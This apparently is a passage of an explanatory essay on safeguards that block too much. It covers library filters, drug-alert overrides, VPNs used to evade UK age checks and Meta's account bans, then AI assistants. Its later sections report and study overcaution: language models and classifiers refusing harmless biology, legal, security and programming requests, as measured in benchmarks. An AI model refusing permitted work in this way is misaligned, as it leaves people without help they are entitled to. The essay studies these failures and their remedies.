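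The other two votes depended even more on this assurance. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that if librarians unblocked pages for adults "without significant delay", there was little to the case. He added that if some libraries could not do this, someone could bring a new case about them. Justice Stephen Breyer compared the burden of asking for a page to be unblocked with that of asking for a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

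In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that people can't sensibly ask for something when they don't know what it is. He compared the filter to a law that made libraries keep many of their books in unmarked, locked rooms that were opened only on request. Some curious readers would get in, he argued, but many would never try. Justice David Souter objected that the law allowed libraries to unblock pages but didn't require them to, and allowed it only for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". He also cited the trial court's statement that unblocking could take days and might be unavailable in small branches.

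The argument about embarrassment came from the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Mark Brown had used the internet to research surgery for his mother's breast cancer and testified that he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off a filter. Emmalyn Rood, who had looked up gay and lesbian issues as a young teenager, said the same. Rehnquist answered that the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to information in a library "without any risk of embarrassment". He may be right about the law, but his answer doesn't contradict the finding that people won't ask for a filter to be turned off if they are embarrassed.

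The trial court also had some figures on how often library patrons asked for pages to be unblocked. The Fulton County library received about six requests a year, Greenville had received 28 in under two years, and Westerville, Ohio, had received fewer than ten since 1999. The court had separate evidence that the filters in these libraries blocked a substantial number of harmless pages, so it took the low numbers as a sign that patrons were reluctant to ask, not that the filters were accurate. Without that evidence, the numbers would have been as ambiguous as YouTube's dispute rate.

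Embarrassment probably wasn't the only reason. Many libraries limited people to half an hour or an hour online a day, and the libraries the government presented as examples sometimes took between 24 hours and a week to decide on a request. The court noted that asking for a page and checking back later would often take longer than reading it. Anyone who could find the same information on another site had little reason to ask.

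The library in Tacoma, Washington, had the best arrangement. Its block screen let users email the staff without giving a name or return address. A librarian, David Biek, also searched the logs for wrongly blocked pages and unblocked them without waiting for a complaint. Some requests still waited several days. Users also had to trust the library to keep them anonymous, because its records could have identified who had asked, although Biek testified that the library didn't use them for this. The logs he searched for the filter's mistakes could also expose users, and he had twice reported apparent attempts to view child abuse material to the police.

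The ruling did not make unblocking routine. ACLU of Rhode Island's *Internet Censorship in RI Public Libraries*, a survey from the year after the law took effect there, found that the main library in Providence routinely refused to unblock anything for adults, and that several other libraries had done little to tell people they could ask. The American Library Association, which lost the case, says in *Internet Filtering* that some libraries are still unwilling or unable to unblock pages. Both organizations oppose the filters, and neither gives a national figure. But Austin Public Library tells users in its *Web Filtering Request for Reconsideration Form* that staff will usually review a request within two weeks. Justice Kennedy would presumably have called that a significant delay, at least if adults there have no quicker way to get a page unblocked.

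### Drug alerts that doctors can dismiss

Letting users override a safeguard themselves removes the wait and the embarrassment. Hospital prescribing software works this way. It warns doctors when they order a drug that the patient is allergic to or that could react badly with another, but they can usually override the warning and carry on. A false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss, so it seems reasonable to set the software to warn about almost anything.

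At two Saudi hospitals, clinical decision support software produced 4,446,730 alerts for about 5.1 million prescribed medicines. For inpatients, it produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff overrode 95% of all the alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

Even the most serious warnings can be overridden almost as often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. Unless the pharmacists missed a great deal, the doctors were nearly always right to override the alert.

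Doctors in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals were right less often when they overrode alerts. Their software used a list of drug interactions that already left out unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers checked eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate, or 68.2%. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

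A sample of the doctors who override the most alerts can't show how often doctors in general are wrong to do so. Still, the difference between the two studies makes sense, because dismissing every alert is usually right when most are pointless and does more harm when fewer are.

Repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook true alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026. At the Saudi hospitals, the overrides that reviewers most often judged inappropriate involved drug allergies, which can cause reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock.

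This changes the usual trade-off between false positives and misses. In an invented example, a hospital's software gives 20 alerts a week. Ten are about real dangers, and doctors act on nine of those. The hospital then makes the software stricter, and it gives 200 alerts a week, 12 of them about real dangers. The doctors stop reading the alerts carefully and act on only six of the 12. The stricter software detects two more real dangers a week, but doctors act on three fewer.

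Good evidence is harder to find on what happens when a hospital cuts the number of alerts. Doctors in the Harvard practices, which used a screened list, overrode 60% of alerts, compared with 88% and 95% in the other two studies. That would fit with doctors paying more attention to a shorter list, but the studies covered different countries, years and kinds of alert, so the screening may have had little to do with the difference.

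Reducing the number of alerts can be easy. At the teaching hospital, 49.8% of the very severe alerts were about the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Some were false alarms because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it may often have warned about patients who were switching from one drug to the other. The software also ignored individual measurements, such as a patient's heart rhythm. Correcting the rule for that one combination could have removed up to half of the very severe alerts without affecting any other warning.

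### Going around the age checks

When a safeguard has no override, people often find a way around it. Drivers knotted their seat belts to silence the buzzer, and AOL's customers in Scunthorpe spelled their town "Sconthorpe". On 25 July 2025 Britain began to require websites with pornography to check that visitors were adults, for example by scanning a face or an identity document. The rule, part of the Online Safety Act, also covers some other material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Many people turned to a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another computer. If that computer is abroad, the user appears to be outside Britain and can avoid the age check.

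VPN apps filled half of the top ten places in Apple's British chart of free apps within days. Proton, a Swiss company, said that hourly sign-ups for its VPN had risen by more than 1,400%. That is weak evidence of mass evasion, because the percentage came without a starting number and Proton had a commercial interest in reporting a large rise. Ofcom, the regulator, later published more useful estimates, in which daily use of VPN apps more than doubled, to about 1.4 million people in August, and had fallen below a million by November.

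So several hundred thousand more people were using a VPN each day at the peak, and perhaps half of that increase lasted into the autumn. The figures don't show how many were children avoiding the check, which is a failure of the safeguard, and how many were legitimate adult users put off by having to give a pornography site a picture of a passport. Some people will also have installed a VPN for work or to watch foreign television, and counts of apps miss VPNs built into browsers.

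The websites' own statistics have a related problem. If a site's recorded number of British visitors halves after it adds age checks, some of the missing visitors have stayed away, and others still visit through VPNs that make them appear to be in another country, such as the Netherlands. An operator that counts the whole drop as children protected would include some children who still use the site.

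A workaround can also bypass protections that the user didn't set out to avoid. A VPN prevents an internet provider from seeing which sites a customer visits, so it can get past the provider's family filter. A teenager who installs one to avoid an age check on a discussion forum may end up with less protection than before the checks began.

### Giving up

People who give up leave no complaint, override or odd traffic, so researchers have to look for expected activity that didn't happen. Jon Penney did this in a 2016 study of the effects of Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, using keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and compared their monthly views from the beginning of 2012 to August 2014.

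Views of encyclopedia articles about terrorism had been rising until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the revelations. Views then dropped abruptly, by between 20 and 30% depending on the calculation, and continued to decline. Reading these articles is legal, and nobody had blocked them or threatened their readers.

Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so a quieter period abroad could have caused some of the decline, although that wouldn't easily explain why it began in the month of the revelations. The study counted views rather than people, so it can't show whether many readers became slightly more careful or a few stopped altogether. It was also about surveillance, which may deter people more than a filter does.

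Some people who never ask a librarian or never dispute a claim have given up in the same way. But here, unlike with Penney's readers, the operator knows exactly whom it blocked and could check a sample of the cases without waiting to hear from those people.

### What makes an appeal usable

An appeal is of little use to people who don't know that they have been blocked, or why. The decision also has to come in time, and somebody other than the accuser should make it. YouTube uploaders with blocked videos once had to wait up to 30 days for a dispute and up to 30 more for an appeal. They can now skip the dispute and get an answer to an appeal within seven days, as Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven* reported, but the claimant still decides. Tacoma used each mistake to correct its filter so that the next person didn't have to ask for access, a step that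 many larger operators neglect.

Meta's account bans are a hard case because the penalty is severe and the facts are disputed. In the summer of 2025, Instagram and Facebook users in several countries said Meta had wrongly banned them, in some cases for child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and over 27,000 signed a petition in which they blamed automated moderation and called the appeals process unfit for purpose. Meta admitted to a fault affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

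These users knew they had been blocked because their accounts were locked. Meta accused them of child exploitation, but they said it had not told them which picture or message had broken the rule, so they had nothing specific to rebut. Many said their appeals were rejected too quickly for a person to have read them. Meta said it used both people and technology to find and remove accounts that broke its rules, but that doesn't show whether a person had read any particular appeal.

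Three of the banned users got their accounts back after the BBC raised their cases with Meta's press office. Those reversals strongly suggest that the bans were mistakes the normal appeal had failed to catch, but they don't show how common such mistakes were. People with a good case are more likely to call a journalist, and some who signed the petition may have deserved their bans. Meta could show how common mistaken bans are by publishing the share of account bans that an independent reviewer would overturn, including bans that nobody appealed.

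It is also uncertain whether Meta learned from the mistakes. Complaints about wrongful deletions continued into November 2026, so either the corrections were not reaching the software or new software was making new mistakes.

Whoever designs an appeal process has to decide how much to ask of the people who use it. If appealing takes no effort, people who were rightly blocked will do it too, and reviewers will have less time for those who were wrongly blocked. If people have to give their name, explain themselves and risk a further penalty, many of those who were rightly blocked won't appeal, but neither will some people with legitimate reasons, such as a man who wants to read about his mother's surgery.

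## How AI assistants came to refuse harmless requests

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can turn down a request in two ways. The language model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Or a separate classifier, like those used with Claude Fable 5, may block the request before the model answers or cut the answer off partway.

Users often can't tell whether a classifier or the model itself blocked their request, but the difference matters for reducing wrong refusals. An operator can quickly change a classifier's threshold, but the classifier can't answer the harmless part of a request. A model can answer that part and explain its refusal, but changing when it refuses usually means retraining it.

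### How a model learns to refuse innocent questions

Safety training can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a Python process", a routine programming question in which "kill" is the standard word for stopping a running program.

In that training, each pair of a harmful request and a refusal slightly changes the numbers inside the model, so that a refusal becomes more likely after that request. But the model uses the same numbers to process every other request. Lu and colleagues describe the side effect with a simple relation, in which A is the harmful request in the training pair and B is any other request:

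increase in the probability of refusing B ∝ similarity of A and B

Similarity here means how strongly training on one request changes the model's output for another. The team measured it between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful. It was high throughout training, so learning to refuse questions about killing people also made the model more likely to refuse the question about Python.

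The team then trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models came to resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but also to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% partway through training.

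A training pair also doesn't mark which part of the request was harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model can also learn to link refusal with "create a video" and "Can you help me". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

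To test the idea, the researchers had another model remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They also made rewordings that kept fewer of the original details. The model they trained was a version of Llama 3 that had previously refused very little.

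| Safety training | Harmless versions refused | Loosest rewordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 20% weight on refusals, 80% on ordinary answers | 71.4% | 45.4% |
| Refusals only | 100% | 96.4% |

The less a harmless request resembled the training request, the less often the model refused it, as the explanation predicts. Mixing in ordinary examples helped, but in another run with about 22,000 of them, the model still refused almost 96% of a set of school maths problems. Commercial assistants refuse far less often, so the experiment is better evidence of how over-refusal arises than of how common it is. The classifiers that flagged African American English made a similar mistake, since nobody had chosen the dialect as a sign of abuse.

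### The early test sets

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was the best-known early case of an AI assistant refusing harmless requests. XSTest, the first test set devoted to over-refusal, came out later that year. With Meta's default instructions, Llama 2 refused well over a third of the test's harmless prompts outright.

Researchers wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand in ten categories, such as words with two meanings and questions about historical events. The test also has 200 harmful prompts, so a model can't do well simply by answering everything. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that XSTest identified models' overreaction to particular words as a main cause of false refusals. AOL made the same mistake in 1995 when it banned the word "breast".

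OR-Bench (2024) used software to rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded harmful. It tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench*. We would expect this pattern if developers had mostly been choosing different thresholds. But a more discerning model can make fewer errors of both kinds, as SafeEyes did among web filters, so the result doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. OR-Bench also includes a subset called OR-Bench-Hard, drawn from prompts that leading models of the time often refused.

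### Gemini's pictures of people

Image generators learn from pictures on the web and tend to reproduce stereotypes, such as by drawing doctors as white men. Google tried to prevent this in Gemini by tuning it to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got similarly inaccurate pictures of America's founders.

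Google gave two explanations. It had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become far more cautious than intended, refusing some ordinary requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Only the refusals were overblocking, since no filter had blocked the requests that produced false pictures. In those cases, Google had overcorrected by applying a default that was reasonable for "a doctor" to requests that already specified who should be in the picture.

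Google then stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, which blocked far more legitimate requests than the original fault had affected. It began to restore the feature about six months later, at first for paying users.

### Test results in 2026

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran 7,664 prompts from public test sets through six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Two other models judged each reply. The table shows four of the sets of harmless prompts. The last two columns are for Claude Opus 5, the only model that an outer classifier blocked at a substantial rate.

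| Test set | Prompts | Refusals written by the six models | Refusals written by Opus 5 | Opus 5 prompts blocked by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 to 11.9% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

Three of the six models each refused only one of 250 XSTest prompts, so the test can hardly distinguish between them. Every model tested on FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder, still refused many prompts. Models have presumably become better at recognizing harmless requests since 2023, but developers can also train on old test sets. Lu and colleagues trained their models on 250 XSTest prompts and listed XSTest among their tests, so only their other test sets can show whether the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

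On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier was responsible for 73.7% of the cases in which Opus 5 failed to answer (17.4 of 23.6 percentage points), though the model might have refused some of those prompts even without it. The share was about 45% on FalseReject and about 62% across all the prompts that the test sets label harmless. Comparing Opus 5 with another company's model on these tests therefore largely means comparing Anthropic's classifier with a model that has almost no classifier in front of it.

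#### Biology

Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how models handle biology. In *BioTIER* (2026), most models answered about 98 to 100% of the harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues ran RefusalBench on 19 models in May and found overall refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how close the prompts are to something dangerous. RefusalBench has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with the same type of work but different targets. The target is an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis in the second, and one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin in the third. The third version is dual-use, so refusing it may be right.

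A high overall refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. Weidener and colleagues also calculated a score called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at recognizing dual-use prompts. On this test at least, refusing more harmless prompts did not make it safer, so the change was an overcorrection. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had encountered such refusals in their own work.

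They suspect the cause lay more in Anthropic's surrounding system than in the model, because 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same standard reason attached. BioTIER also found that over-refusal came almost entirely from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, and that the harmless prompts Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. This pattern could come from a safety margin or from a classifier that can't tell where the danger starts.

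### When users explain themselves

Two studies found that when people who ask about crime or hacking for their work explain who they are, assistants become less willing to help.

Kucherenko and colleagues tested four small models of the kind that a court or law firm can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. The models had no outside classifier, so every refusal came from the models themselves. The team gave each model 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts on subjects such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Stating a legal role significantly increased refusals in three of the four models, while the fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused. In two of those three, stating a legal role caused more refusals than telling the model to ignore the usual content restrictions.

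The team then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. When the prompt mentioned the supreme court, Llama 3.1's refusals rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French. The other two models refused almost nothing with or without the mention, so a court could have avoided most of the problem by choosing a different model.

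In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,390 real requests from an American competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models, which date from 2024, refused or answered vaguely in 12.2% of cases. This failure rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for the others. It was 21.8% when students said they were authorized and 11.6% when they did not.

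Requests that mention authorization may concern more sensitive tasks, so the team removed the statements of authorization and tried the same requests again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves caused many of the refusals.

The researchers think models may have learned that attackers often falsely claim to be authorized. If so, the suspicion could be reasonable for a public assistant, where many people who say this may be lying, but it makes no sense inside a court, where nearly every such claim is true. The model can't check the claim, and it evidently doesn't adjust to where it is running.

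### What refusals do to users

There is less evidence about the effect on users than about refusal rates. Lan Gao and colleagues examined more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools, according to the University of Chicago. Fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. One person described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it", a chilling effect in Penney's sense. Because people who post about moderation are more likely to have had trouble with it, the study can't show how many other users gave up.

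Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, review earlier studies in which users found an assistant's brief refusals more frustrating than replies with an explanation or some safe information. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a similar finding but adds that users still preferred a full answer. A better explanation can therefore make a wrong refusal less unpleasant, but it doesn't replace the missing help.

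Li and colleagues also tested how 16 models refused 200 harmful requests. Most models usually justified a refusal by calling the request wrong rather than by citing a company rule. That may be fair to someone who wants help with a crime, but if a model words its mistaken refusals the same way, it wrongly accuses people as well as failing to help them.

Mental health is a harder case, because a refusal may sometimes be good for the user. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had been refused when they sought support. The professionals rated refusals as slightly more helpful than the users did, but in such a small survey the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups thought the long-term effects of refusals were better than the immediate ones.

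### Training models to tell the difference

The most direct remedy is to train a model on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones built from the refusal triggers. The model's refusals fell from almost 96% to 1% on school maths problems and from 99.9% to 59.2% on OR-Bench-Hard. On every harmless test set, this model still refused more often than it had before safety training, although the researchers write that their method brings refusals below that level. The model also answered more harmful requests. On one test it answered 8.0% instead of 1.4%, compared with 85.7% before any safety training.

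Contrastive training changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts a request into. Lu and colleagues add a stage before the usual safety training that pushes the representations of harmful requests away from those of harmless requests that sound similar. Learning to refuse the harmful requests should then make the model less likely to refuse the harmless ones by mistake. They report that this reduces over-refusal and keeps the safety benefits. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, combined contrastive training with a second technique and beat the next-best method by up to 14% in relative terms, so these methods may be approaching their limits.

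Some over-refusal can also be removed without any training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the probabilities a model gave to possible first words of its reply to a video game question, "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" "I", which began its refusal, had a probability of 60.8%, while "Sure" was still a candidate at 0.41%. The paper's method runs the model a second time with an instruction to refuse everything, then compares the two sets of probabilities to find the words associated with refusal. It makes those words less likely if the model seems unsure about refusing and more likely if it seems confident.

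Across three small models, this method reduced refusals of harmless prompts by an average of 10.35 percentage points and left refusals of malicious prompts almost unchanged. So, at least on those tests, the extra refusals of harmless prompts had not made the models safer. Even with the method, one model still refused 63% of the OR-Bench prompts. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports an improvement of similar size for harmless requests in emotional language. The number that received a real answer rose from 98 to 112 out of 128 on one model and from 110 to 119 on another.

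### Giving the safe part of an answer

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to judge what the user intended and then either answer or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They used two wordings to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model gave full details when the wording was neutral and refused when it sounded more threatening. This meant that a criminal could get the information by wording the request carefully, and that a professional who worded it clumsily might be refused.

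The new training judges the answer instead. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Here is how that might work for a request whose full answer would be dangerous, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
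| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For a harmless request, a full answer would score 1 on both counts, so a bare refusal would lose nine-tenths of the available reward.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects. The new version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison, human raters found the new version's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the old version's 30% of the time, and the two were about equally safe. But when OpenAI's software graded the answers, most of the gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the new version offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The gain on harmless prompts was small.

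It can even make things worse for some legitimate users. When asked the neutral question about fireworks, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested official standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist. That is safer than o3's answer but less useful to a licensed technician. A test that counts only outright refusals might miss this loss, because the assistant gave some help. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench gave such hedged, partial help with dual-use prompts.

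### Principles that count unhelpfulness as a cost

Developers also write down how they want a model to weigh refusing harmless requests against helping with harmful ones. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm. This is the decision rule for thresholds stated in words, with the share of senders who mean harm as the base rate.

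No published test seems to isolate the effect of such principles. Claude Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard, as Anthropic would hope, but the models differ in many other ways, and the classifier had already stopped some prompts that Opus 5 might have refused. The principles also guide only the model, not the classifier, which blocked almost three times as many harmless prompts on that test set as the model refused.

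### From test prompts to real traffic

A model's refusal rate on a test set of harmless prompts overstates how often it refuses harmless requests in real use, because researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the test prompts. If 1 in 100 real harmless requests were as difficult as those prompts, the model would wrongly refuse about 3,000 of these difficult requests in every million harmless ones. If only 1 in 10,000 were, it would refuse about 30. The test set doesn't measure how common such requests are, and their frequency also depends on the user. A network defender may make them all day, while a child doing maths homework almost never does.

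A good result on artificial prompts also does not guarantee a good result on real ones. *PGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared several detectors of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that four of them blocked. XSTest and OR-Bench are artificial tests, Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions, and WildChat is a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

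| Detector | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| GradSafe | 14.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

YuFeng-XGuard did best on OR-Bench but blocked a tenth of the real requests from WildChat. GradSafe blocked the fewest of those requests, despite doing worst on XSTest. This is partly because GradSafe is lax, as it also did far worse than the others at detecting one set of disguised harmful requests. The team treats the WildChat requests as harmless, but real users sometimes ask for harmful things, so some of these blocks may have been correct.

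Refusals are hard to count accurately. Many studies search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When Jordan compared this method with using two models as judges, it overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8% instead of 20.9%), because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It understated Opus 5's rate (7.0% instead of 11.5%), because that model refuses in a more conversational way. The method can also miss replies that sympathize with the user but never answer the question.

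The developers could settle most of this by checking a random sample of the requests their models and classifiers turned down. OpenAI's 9,000 prompts came from real traffic, but only from safety-related conversations, so they can't show how often ChatGPT refuses harmless requests overall.

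## The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, June to December 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and critical infrastructure, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). Anthropic set the classifiers to catch most questions about biology and chemistry, dangerous or not.

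In Anthropic's own apps, a request that set off a classifier usually still got an answer. The system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and its early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average hides large differences between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biology student could see one after almost every question. The figure also leaves out biologists who gave up on Fable 5 and chose Opus 4.8 themselves.

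### The safety margin

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it was blocking more because it worried about well-resourced people seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they beat specialized software without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

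In cybersecurity the classifiers were more selective. Anthropic later published the four categories they were meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until it can identify legitimate users |
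| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, teaching | Allow, while accepting some blocks |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the last two rows that the classifiers block anyway. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users.

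The decision rule for thresholds partly justifies a margin, because a miss in these subjects could be catastrophic. Anthropic also wanted protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a safeguard. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly. If the boundary is close to the dangerous requests, a slight shift lets some of them through, but if it is well inside harmless territory, the same shift only gets the attacker an answer that was probably harmless anyway. A test on ordinary traffic won't show this benefit, because ordinary users aren't trying to trick the safeguard.

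### What users ran into

Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

A small self-published test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, checked how often the safeguards blocked legitimate questions. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions from a public set, 15 for each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

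| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A blocked medical question asked which of the senses rely on chemicals.

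The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Across the four subjects with any blocks it was 72%, and across the other four it was zero. The test used the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random sample. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, but with so few questions, up to a fifth of all such questions might still have got through. Biology and virology differed by only four questions, which could well be chance, so the test is weak evidence that the classifier treated school biology as more dangerous than virology. The results also come from a single point in time, and Anthropic could change the classifier at any time.

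The write-up concludes that the classifier apparently couldn't distinguish coursework from research. But Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology, so a classifier that followed this policy perfectly would have produced nearly the same table. The test shows how broad the rule was, but not how well the classifier could have applied a narrower one.

The model itself hardly ever blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 also gives results for Fable 5 without the classifiers. The model refused 0.01% of prompts about sensitive but harmless subjects when it had no extra instructions, and 0.59% with the instructions used on Anthropic's website.

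#### How much the fallback helped

The exam test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the blocked questions returned errors instead of answers from Opus. If a program had been running several copies of the model on one job, a single error could have stopped the whole job. Companies that built their own software on Fable 5 also got only a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

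When the fallback did work, it recovered most of the correct answers lost to blocking, at least on exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on graduate-level science questions with the fallback on, and at 55.6% when it counted each refusal as a wrong answer. So Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5's safeguards blocked them. The company's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

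The safeguards may have hurt performance more on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, safeguards interrupted about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those Opus took over. The interrupted tasks could have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the loss exactly. But people who pay for the most capable model often want it for long, difficult work, where a weaker substitute is presumably less useful than on an exam question.

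By the decision rule, a fallback justifies a stricter threshold than a refusal would, because each wrong block does less damage. It still has costs, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out:

- The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and may fall back again because the original question is still in it.
- The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memories, so a web page that the user never saw can trigger a block.
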